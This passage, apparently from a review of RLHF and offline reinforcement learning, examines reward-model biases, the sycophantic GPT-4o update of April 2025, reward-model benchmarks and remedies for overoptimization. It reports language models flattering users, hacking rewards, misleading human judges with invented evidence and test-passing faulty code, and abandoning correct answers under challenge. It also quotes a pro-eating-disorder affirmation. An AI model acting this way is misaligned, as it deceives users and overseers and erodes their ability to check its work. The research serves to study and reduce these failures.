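They tested reward models on such replies using 187 pairs, each containing a safe response and a harmful one to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. A reward model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, one trained on harmlessness labels 3.7% of the time, and one trained on both 25.1% of the time. They then trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This reduced the rate of preferring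 harmful responses to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

To get this result, the researchers had to hide the context. In the original dataset, a reward model could infer from the prompt which standard the raters had used, so the researchers relabelled half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. Pooling the two sets of labels probably does less harm when a reward model can infer the standard from the prompt.

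### Length, lists and confident tone

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the effect of long answers, bullet points and a confident tone as "surface-feature confounding". This is a loose use of "confounding", because length is part of the answer, whereas a confounder such as severity of illness exists before the doctor chooses a drug. In Fokoué's diagram, the surface features come after the response, on the path to the reward model's estimate. Developers can test the effect of such features by having an answer rewritten without them, as they can with the PRISM answers about South Africa's president.

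A reward model can overvalue length because raters like it for its own sake, which biases the labels. It can also do so because longer answers in the data happen to be better. In that case the labels are sound, and the developer needs more pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

Such pairs can be scarce. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied two features that often go together, truthfulness and following instructions. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in which the two features favour different answers is

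1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

When two features are uncorrelated, they favor different responses in half the pairs. That share falls to 28% at a correlation of 0.63, the level in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, and to 14% at 0.9. Only these conflicting pairs show how raters weigh one feature against the other. When the researchers increased the correlation in the training data from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on conflicting pairs, but only from 69.3% to 67.6% on pairs like those in training.

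*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed that reinforcement learning can amplify a slight bias towards length. In one of the paper's three datasets, people had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but training increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, just 2% of the gain in reward remained, compared with 27% and 53% in the other two datasets. Most comparisons had been hard for the reward models to learn, and the models' most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer.

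They then discarded the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On the first dataset, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, close to the 58% with the real reward model. The judges may have been biased towards length, but when the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, even though it was longer still.

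Balancing the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed effects. On the first dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On technical questions, the trained model wrote much shorter answers, which the judges preferred to the answers from standard training 57% of the time.

Later systems show similar problems with other features. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the share of replies with emojis jumped in versions 11 and 12. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred version 12's replies to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In the randomized test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had optimized too hard against the first reward model, and changed the rating guidelines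 and training data to reduce emojis. Emojis can't be the whole explanation, since version 11 also used many and had increased the same measure by 18.2%.

Rewarding a confident tone can do more harm than rewarding emojis. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared two equally accurate reward models that did not check facts. One gave high scores to confident, specific statements, and the other to displays of diligence. Language models trained against the first invented details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of test questions. Those trained against the second deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. Comparing the reward models' accuracy would not have predicted these different faults.

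### Reward models designed to ignore surface features

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to remove such features without listing them in advance. Their model, CausalRM, splits its internal summary of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one, which they call causal. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever helps the prediction. Training also limits how much information each part carries and requires that the full summary can be reconstructed from both parts together.

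| | Standard reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences predicted, mathematics | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Preferences predicted, other mathematics datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Preferences predicted, dialogue | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Preferences predicted, other dialogue datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Correct answers after reinforcement learning, mathematics | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| Correct answers after reinforcement learning, other mathematics datasets | 83.1% | 89.6% |

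The last two rows are the most persuasive because they measure whether the trained language model solves problems. CausalRM's lead on them is small, since the best competing method reached 72.5% and 88.5%. In mathematics, the competing reward models gave longer answers lower scores, the opposite of what Singhal and colleagues had found, so a fixed penalty on length would have made the bias worse.

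Yang and colleagues also planted a misleading feature by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. On test answers where the phrase appeared at random, the standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than a version trained on clean data. CausalRM lost only 1.7 points.

It is not obvious why the method works. The planted phrase predicts people's choices, so the second network's training should push the phrase out of the part the score ignores and into the part that determines the score. Preference labels alone don't show whether a feature caused a choice or merely accompanied it. The limit on information may explain much of the benefit, since a competing method that relies on such a limit lost only 4.0 points. If raters sincerely prefer long answers, length is a cause of their choices, and a method that finds causes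 should keep it.

### Editing a reward model to see what changes

Researchers can directly test what a reward model's bias does by changing the bias and retraining the language model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this 54 times with a small, 1.7-billion-parameter language model in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. Earlier training had already led the model to put about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers in a typical answer.

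The researchers measured how much a feature added to an answer's score by deleting it, leaving the rest of the answer alone, and averaging the drop in score. They then made eight edited reward models that gave more or less reward for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They trained all eight on the same pairs of answers and adjusted only the labels. A ninth reward model, the placebo, kept the original rewards for these features. The researchers continued training six starting models against each of the nine, so differences from the placebo runs show the effect of the edits.

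Before any run, they forecast how each feature would change:

change in feature ≈ κ × Cov(feature, change in score)

The covariance measures whether answers with more of the feature gain more from the edit than other answers to the same prompt, and κ is a constant fitted to the results. Suppose the current model writes answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the edit raises the scores of the two longest because they contain headers. The formula then predicts longer answers as well as more headers, although nobody intended to reward length.

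The researchers excluded two of the eight edits, under a rule they had set beforehand, because answers grew so long that many hit the length limit. For the other six, the forecast predicted the same direction of change for every starting model in 20 cases, and all 20 predictions were correct. It accounted for 82% of the changes in headers, list markers and length. A forecast based only on the rewards set for particular features accounted for 50%. It missed almost all of the change in length because the edited reward models had also begun to score longer answers higher. A developer who corrects one surface feature may therefore unintentionally alter another.

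Quality was harder to forecast. The researchers measured the gap between the proxy score and the gold reward, which was the average score from two stronger reward models. During steps 20 to 30 of training, the forecast ranking of the six edits by their effect on this gap had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the measured ranking. By step 200 the correlation was −0.77, so a developer who compared these edits after a short run would have chosen badly. The language model had changed most after edits that reduced the reward for headers, but a follow-up test did not confirm that larger changes lower the gold reward.

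The forecasts stayed accurate for longer when Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the original reward model with three better ones, as a developer might in practice. Early in training, the gold reward rose and the gap shrank under all three, and their ranking was the same at step 200. Answers still became longer and more heavily formatted. Some of the extra formatting may have been useful, or the stronger reward models may also be biased toward formatting. Only human readers could settle which explanation is right.

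## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the tests that missed its flaws

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. The tests before the release, including one on real users, had given good results. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, at the end of April. A more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

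### A reward from thumbs-up clicks

OpenAI trains its chat models against a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

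An invented example shows how changes that are harmless on their own can combine badly. Suppose that agreeing with a user's mistake lowers an answer's score by 0.5 points on the primary signal and raises it by 1 point on the thumbs signal. If developers add the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.3, agreeing still lowers the total score by 0.2 points. If they instead halve the weight of the primary signal, agreeing lowers the total by 0.25 points. If they do both, agreeing raises the total by 0.05 points, so training favours it.

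*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as affirming a user's belief even when it conflicts with fact or sound judgement. The paper proves that weak optimization increases sycophancy if answers that go along with false beliefs score higher on average than answers that correct them. Under strong optimization, the average matters less, and a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can be enough to increase it.

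The effect is also largest on questions where the original model sometimes agreed with a false claim and sometimes corrected it. Suppose the model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and agreeable answers score one point higher than corrections. Under the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, that share rises to 54% with a penalty weight of 1, and to 76% with a weight of 0.5. If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, the shares would be 2.7% and 6.9%.

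Shapira and colleagues found in their own experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this preference shifted the trained model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because its accounts include no weights or scores.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which used fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some of them said that its behaviour felt "slightly off". They were not specifically checking for sycophancy, and no other test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the good evaluation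 and A/B test results than to the impressions of a few staff.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations praising hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

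By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would take hands-on testing more seriously and, for some releases, let volunteers try the model first. In its earlier account, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

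### A randomized test of the wrong outcome

The sepsis researchers' evaluations went wrong because doctors had chosen treatments for reasons missing from the records. An A/B test avoids that problem because it assigns versions to users at random. OpenAI also didn't have to estimate the new version's performance from conversations with the old one, so there were no importance weights to shrink the effective sample size. The test probably showed correctly whether people liked the new version, which OpenAI measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model.

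Suppose people ask a chatbot about their plans, and one plan in five is a bad idea. The old version warns against 75% of the bad plans and the new version against 25%. Users give a thumbs-up to half of the warnings and to 80% of the endorsements. Approval rises from 57.5% to 72.5% for answers about bad plans, and by three points across all plans. An A/B test would show this as an improvement, and testing ten million people would only measure the three points more precisely, although users now get a third as many of the warnings they need.

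The vasopressin program had a similar weakness, since part of its reward came from measurements that can improve while patients don't. But the VASSPR trial tested the general idea of giving vasopressin earlier by comparing survival, whereas OpenAI's A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the company had just added to the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had warned about this kind of overlap. Developers often judge a reward model by training a language model on it and asking people whether they approve of the results. The paper points out that the failures of training and evaluation will then be correlated, because the reward model also learned from human approval.

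OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer A/B test might have exposed the problem if users tired of the flattery and gave lower ratings, but not if they kept enjoying it.

The clicks came from ordinary use, so confounding may have affected the training signal, but it isn't needed to explain what happened. OpenAI says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, and a reward built on such feedback would favour them too, even if the feedback came from a random sample of users.

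### Benchmarks for reward models

OpenAI's offline evaluations tested the finished language model. Developers also test reward models before training a language model against them, because a full training run is expensive. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of test cases in which the reward model gives the best answer the highest score.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to each question from other tests. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench 2 generally chose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

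The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model, from the Tulu 3 family, against each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 across nine tasks.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu models | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
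| Three built from Tulu, with poor scores | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models. Among the nine in the first row, it had almost no predictive value, and the best result overall came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The three reward models with the highest scores were also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but they barely improved the language model. When the three poor reward models are excluded, the correlation between benchmark score and final result is about −0.7.

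That negative figure depends on which reward models Malik and colleagues included, and they attribute the weak results to the mismatch between the reward models and the language model. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the high-scoring one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had also found a negative correlation, among top reward models, between scores on the original RewardBench and results after training.

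Malik and colleagues reported the best version of the language model from each training run. This is a sensible way to compare what reward models can achieve, but it hides any later decline from overoptimization. A developer without a trustworthy final test would not know which version to keep.

### Why an accurate reward model can train badly

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by randomly reversing different shares of the training labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and compared the other nine with it. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n sampling and at 0.64 with the outcome of reinforcement learning, accounting for about 57% and 41% of the variation. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to very different results.

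Part of the reason is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that the most informative test pairs for reinforcement learning set one of the best answers against a middling one, while for best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor answers were more informative. Reinforcement learning pushes the model further towards high-scoring answers, so mistakes among the best answers matter more. However, their reward models differed because of random label errors, and a taste for flattery that most users share is not a random error. If the test labels reflect the same taste, a reward model that has learned it will score higher on accuracy.

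Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives a poor answer 0.50, a fair one 0.51 and a good one 0.52 ranks them correctly. But the algorithm changes an answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average, so these scores would hardly change the language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the minimum training time for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of the scores' variance, so with a thousandth of the variance, the minimum is ten times as long.

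They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, treating a strong reward model's scores as the true reward and putting all rewards on a common scale. After one pass through the training prompts, the variance of the scores correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, while accuracy on the language model's own answers correlated at −0.28. An average of the two correlated most strongly, at 0.94. The comparison covered only a few rewards, including one constructed to be perfectly accurate with very little variance, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement. High variance helps a language model learn quickly, even from an inaccurate reward, but with longer training the less accurate rewards were more likely to lead to overoptimization.

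Some errors in a reward model can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which an answer's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.8. The mediocre answer's probability grows at a rate of 0.10 × 1.6, or 0.16, and the best answer's at only 0.01 × 1.8, or 0.018. Training drifts towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would be less accurate, but training would go straight to the best answer.

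Shang and colleagues designed a version of accuracy that does not penalize these harmless mistakes, and tested it with 13 reward models and four small language models. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

A developer can therefore use a benchmark to rule out very bad reward models, but not to choose reliably among decent ones. Most of these experiments also used another reward model as the ground truth, so they don't test what happens when people misjudge the answers.

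### Higher approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers paid the judges more for correct judgements and did not tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

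For the reading task, they trained one model with a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model. They had noticed that people tend to check a program with a couple of simple tests, so they instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available. The correlation between this reward and human judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between the judges themselves.

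| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so the higher approval came mostly from answers that were wrong but more convincing. In the reading task, which had only two options, people did worse with the specific reward than they would have by tossing a coin.

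The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more believable. One argument included invented statistics, which a judge cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but only the original's failed the judges' checks. Training favoured whatever earned the reward, which led to misleading answers that nobody had asked for.

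The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The judges had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

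The size of the effect may differ in other settings. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and three minutes is very little time to check such a long passage. People with more time or better tools would catch more errors. But someone who clicks a thumbs-up button in ChatGPT has probably spent less than three minutes checking the answer, and is not paid for judging it correctly.

The flaw in the GPT-4o update was easier to catch because the model's tone struck some testers as odd, and the problem was plain within days. OpenAI has promised to give such impressions more weight, which should help with flaws that a reader can sense, but a well-argued wrong answer won't seem odd. Wen, Zhong and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models can be misled just as the people in the study were.

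Gottesman and colleagues had only about 25 usable patients for judging their sepsis treatment policy, but they knew which of them had died. A chatbot's developer can collect thousands of new answers in an afternoon and may still not know how many are good. If the judges favour the same answers as the reward model, the developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judges' approval.

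### Sycophancy in newer systems

The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues describes a comparison of twelve leading models in which sycophancy increased with capability. It suggests that more capable models are better at working out what a user believes, and so at echoing it.

A model can also flatter people by giving in too easily. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models inside the software that lets them work as agents. The paper argues that when a person questions an answer, the model treats the question as evidence that the answer was wrong. RLHF could teach this habit, since a person who asks a chatbot to think again has often spotted a mistake. This explanation fits the data but is unproven, because the researchers could not look inside the models.

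The habit matters because European law and American guidance both treat human oversight as a main safeguard for high-stakes uses of AI. An overseer who challenges a correct answer may get a wrong one in return, and the paper points out that giving way looks the same to an observer as correcting an error. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a person asks it to reconsider all of them. If it corrects 15 wrong answers and replaces 15 right answers with wrong ones, its score is still 80. Without an answer key, the person could easily take all 30 changes for improvements.

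## Remedies tried in both fields

Policies learned from past data tend to make mistakes where the data are sparse. To prevent this, a developer can keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data, give lower scores to actions with little evidence, or collect new evidence about the actions the policy favours. Researchers have tried all three on treatment policies and on language models. They can measure how well a remedy works on language models, but most clinical tests rely on the kind of off-policy evaluation that misled researchers in earlier studies.

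### Measuring coverage

The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy departs from the data. In its simplest form, it is the largest ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the behaviour policy's. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, doctors left 5% of severely ill patients untreated, so a policy that never treats anyone has a coefficient of 1/0.05, or 20. A policy that treats every severely ill patient and otherwise copies the doctors has a coefficient of 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

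The coefficient limits how much damage errors can do:

average error under the new policy ≤ coverage coefficient × average error under the behaviour policy

Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except one, which it overrates by one point, and the original language model writes that response once in 1,000 times. The average error on the original model's responses is 0.001 points, which would look excellent in a test. But if the overrated response now has the highest score, an unconstrained optimizer will produce it every time. The coefficient is then 1,000, and the average error rises to one point.

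Requiring the reward model to have a lower average error would not prevent optimization toward a bad response that the model overrates. If the response is rare enough in the data, the model can overrate it, score the rest accurately, and still meet the stricter requirement. An optimizer with no limit on how far it can shift toward that response can then learn to produce it. Learned sepsis treatment policies can fail in the same way by choosing a rare dose whose value is overestimated.

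### Staying near the data

Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all available actions, even those doctors rarely choose. Batch-constrained Q-learning considers only actions that doctors choose reasonably often in similar patients. Suppose doctors choose one dose 60% of the time, another 30% and a third 10%. If the program ignores any dose chosen less than 0.3 times as often as the most common one, the cut-off is 18%, and only the first two doses remain. The coefficient for that decision can't exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3.

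Limiting a learned policy to doses that doctors commonly chose guards against favoring a dose because two or three patients who received it happened to survive. The limit is less effective over a whole stay because the ratios of the policy's probabilities to the doctors' multiply across decisions, and their product could reach about 6 million after thirteen decisions. The limit also doesn't address confounding, since doctors can make a common choice for reasons missing from the records.

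The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose, but it keeps the language model near the reference model, which may not have written the responses that people compared. In medicine, the clinicians whom the policy imitates are usually the ones who produced the records. But a language-model developer may use a general reward model fitted to votes on other companies' chatbots. A response can then be ordinary for the reference model but unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

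### When a KL limit fails

Optimization can go wrong even when the KL divergence is small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small divergence gives no protection if the reward model's scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls only slowly as the scores rise.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t². The original model then writes a response with a score above 1,000 once in a million times. A new model could write such responses once in 1,000 times and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least about one point, at a KL divergence of only about 0.006. If it instead favored responses with scores above a million, the same gain would require a divergence of about 0.00001. If those high scores are errors, the true quality of the responses would hardly change. By contrast,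 if scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a one-point gain requires a divergence of at least 0.5 under the limit that Aouad and colleagues used.

Kwa and colleagues also found conditions under which the penalty works. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality. In Gans's example of three responses, the scores had no heavy tail, but a weak penalty still reduced quality because the error was largest for the worst response.

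Researchers tested two open reward models for heavy tails by scoring 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The distributions were mostly bell-shaped. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Writing the best of these 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 but raise the average score by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the overoptimization seen so far, though future reward models could have them. Developers can avoid the failure that heavy tails cause by capping the scores, and survival rewards in the sepsis studies already have a cap.

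### A stronger penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak even for ordinary, bounded scores. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it stays small even when a rare response becomes common. The paper adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the ratio is 10,000, but its logarithm is only about 9.

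Suppose the reward model scores a one-in-a-million response one point higher than every other response. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy gives that response about 2% of the time. With a weight of 0.05, the policy gives it 99.8% of the time. With both penalties, the response stays at about 9 in a million when each has weight 0.1, and about 18 in a million when each has weight 0.05.

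Applying both penalties to Gans's three responses shows the benefit and the cost. The original model's average quality was 0.743.

| Penalty weight | Quality with KL only | Quality with KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.790 |
| 0.03 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.784 | 0.867 |
| 0.005 | 0.555 | 0.851 |

The combined penalty raises the best achievable quality only slightly, to about 0.87. Its main advantage is that quality suffers much less if a developer sets the weight too low. At a weight of 0.1, however, the penalty limits useful improvement.

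To use this in practice, Huang and colleagues changed one line of direct preference optimization, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. They proved that, with a well-chosen weight, the new method's shortfall against any chosen policy is at most proportional to

√(C / n)

where n is the number of comparisons and C is the chosen policy's coverage coefficient, here an average of the probability ratios over the responses it gives. A policy with four times the coefficient needs four times as many comparisons. For ordinary DPO, the guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even when a good and well-covered policy exists.

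They conclude that overoptimization is partly a fault of the algorithms, which could do better with the same comparisons. Adding an imitation term to DPO, a popular fix, does not achieve their method's guarantee for realistic language models. That guarantee requires that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reference model wrote the responses, and that the language model can represent the ideal policy. The best weight for the penalty depends on coverage, which the developer does not know. No penalty of this kind can help an algorithm find an excellent response that the data almost never contain.

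### Scoring uncertain actions lower

Pessimism changes the scores instead of restricting the policy. In an earlier example, 60% of severely ill patients survived on the usual treatment, which gave it a value of +20 on a scale from −100 to +100. A harmful dose had a value of +100 because the only two patients who received it survived. Suppose the program subtracts 150/√n from each value, where n is the number of patients who received the treatment. The usual treatment, with 400 patients, drops to 12.5. The harmful dose drops to about −6, so the program no longer recommends it.

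The same rule can reject a better treatment when few patients have received it. If 70% of patients survive on a third dose, its value is +40. With data from 50 patients, its cautious score is about 19 and the program chooses it, but with data from only 20, the score is about 6 and the program keeps the usual treatment.

Conservative Q-learning gets a similar effect without counting patients, which would be impractical for a neural network. For each recorded decision, it adds this penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

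α [ log Σ e^Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

The sum runs over all actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest value in that state, so training lowers the estimated value of whichever action looks best and raises that of the action the doctor chose. If they are the same action, the two effects nearly cancel. Implicit Q-learning instead avoids the problem by learning only from recorded actions and giving more weight to the better results among them.

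In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) tried both methods on 376,310 insulin decisions in intensive care. They kept the original timing of measurements and doses because dividing records into blocks had distorted earlier evaluations. Both learned policies scored above the clinicians in a retrospective evaluation. The reward was the next blood glucose reading, so the evaluation did not measure survival.

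Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, added a pessimistic penalty to implicit Q-learning. The penalty reduces the reward for a recorded decision more the further it is from the ten most similar decisions in the data, but exempts the 30% of decisions with the closest neighbours. In a simulation of a one-legged robot, the penalty raised the average score from 80 to 99, and the results varied much less between training runs. It made little difference on two other simulated robots.

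On the MIMIC-III sepsis data, the penalty reduced overall agreement with clinicians from 69% to 64% but increased agreement in the last few decisions of each stay from 75% to 86%. The program also rated its own choices slightly above the clinicians', which it had not done without the penalty. These results are weak evidence about how patients would fare, because pessimism is supposed to correct the program's own value estimates, and agreeing with the last treatments of a patient who died is not obviously a success. The penalty also applies only to decisions in the records, so it directly lowers the value of unusual treatments that doctors gave but not of treatments they never gave.

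Luo and colleagues found that conservative Q-learning scored lower than ordinary deep Q-learning on sepsis data. The conservative method may have removed overestimates of treatment benefit, or it may have missed real improvements. Their evaluation could not distinguish these explanations, since it also ranked random doses above those doctors gave.

### Too much pessimism

With language models, researchers can see when a training method is too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compared several methods by the highest gold reward each reached. Ordinary proximal policy optimization reached 1.20, while a pessimistic method that maximized the worst-case reward reached 0.79.

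They attribute the poor result to the method's definition of the worst case. Suppose a reward model scores two responses 1 and 0, and the developer allows for errors totalling up to two points. In the worst case, the response the policy uses most is worth two points less than its score. The policy does best in that case by using both responses equally, which ignores the reward model's ranking.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet instead minimize regret, which is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward available if the errors were known. Using the first response 75% of the time and the second 25% limits the regret to 0.75. The policy averages 1.25 instead of 2 if the second response is really worth 2, and 2.25 instead of 3 if the first is really worth 3. Using each response half the time could lead to a regret of 1.5. This cautious method keeps some of the ranking, and it reached a gold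 reward of 1.43 in their experiment.

The comparison used a gold reward model instead of people, and reporting the peak assumes that a developer knows when to stop. Even so, the comparison shows that a remedy can be safer in theory but worse in practice than no remedy, and a sepsis researcher could choose such a remedy without finding out that it was worse.

### Combining several reward models

Another way to be cautious is to train several reward models and check where their scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining such an ensemble with conservative optimization. For example, a developer can train the language model to maximize the lowest score, so that a response earns a high reward only if every reward model scores it highly.

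Disagreement among reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.8 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.6, for a total of 1.0. Averaging five models reduces the total only to 0.84, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.8. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove shared errors either, so if all five models overrate flattery by a point, the lowest score is also a point too high. Reward models are likely to share errors because developers often build them from similar networks and train them on the same comparisons.

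Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that averaging reward models gave no significant advantage over using the latest one. Averaging and taking the lowest score both worked better when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

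Running several reward models also takes a lot of compute. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) instead used one network and averaged its scores over several versions of the instructions for judging a response, and over repeated runs of the final scoring step with parts of it randomly switched off. In a small experiment, the gold reward kept rising throughout training with this method, but rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model. Averaging may not be the main reason for the improvement. On one dataset, adding an instruction raised the reward model's accuracy from 64.3% to 73.0%, and both kinds of averaging together raised it only to 75.5%. The gold model also came from the same family as the reward model, so the two may have shared errors.

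### Collecting new comparisons

The most direct remedy for poor coverage is to collect data from the new policy. In iterated RLHF, the developer repeats the cycle of comparisons and training with responses from the latest language model. That model becomes the behaviour policy, so the coverage coefficient starts again at 1 and grows only as training continues.

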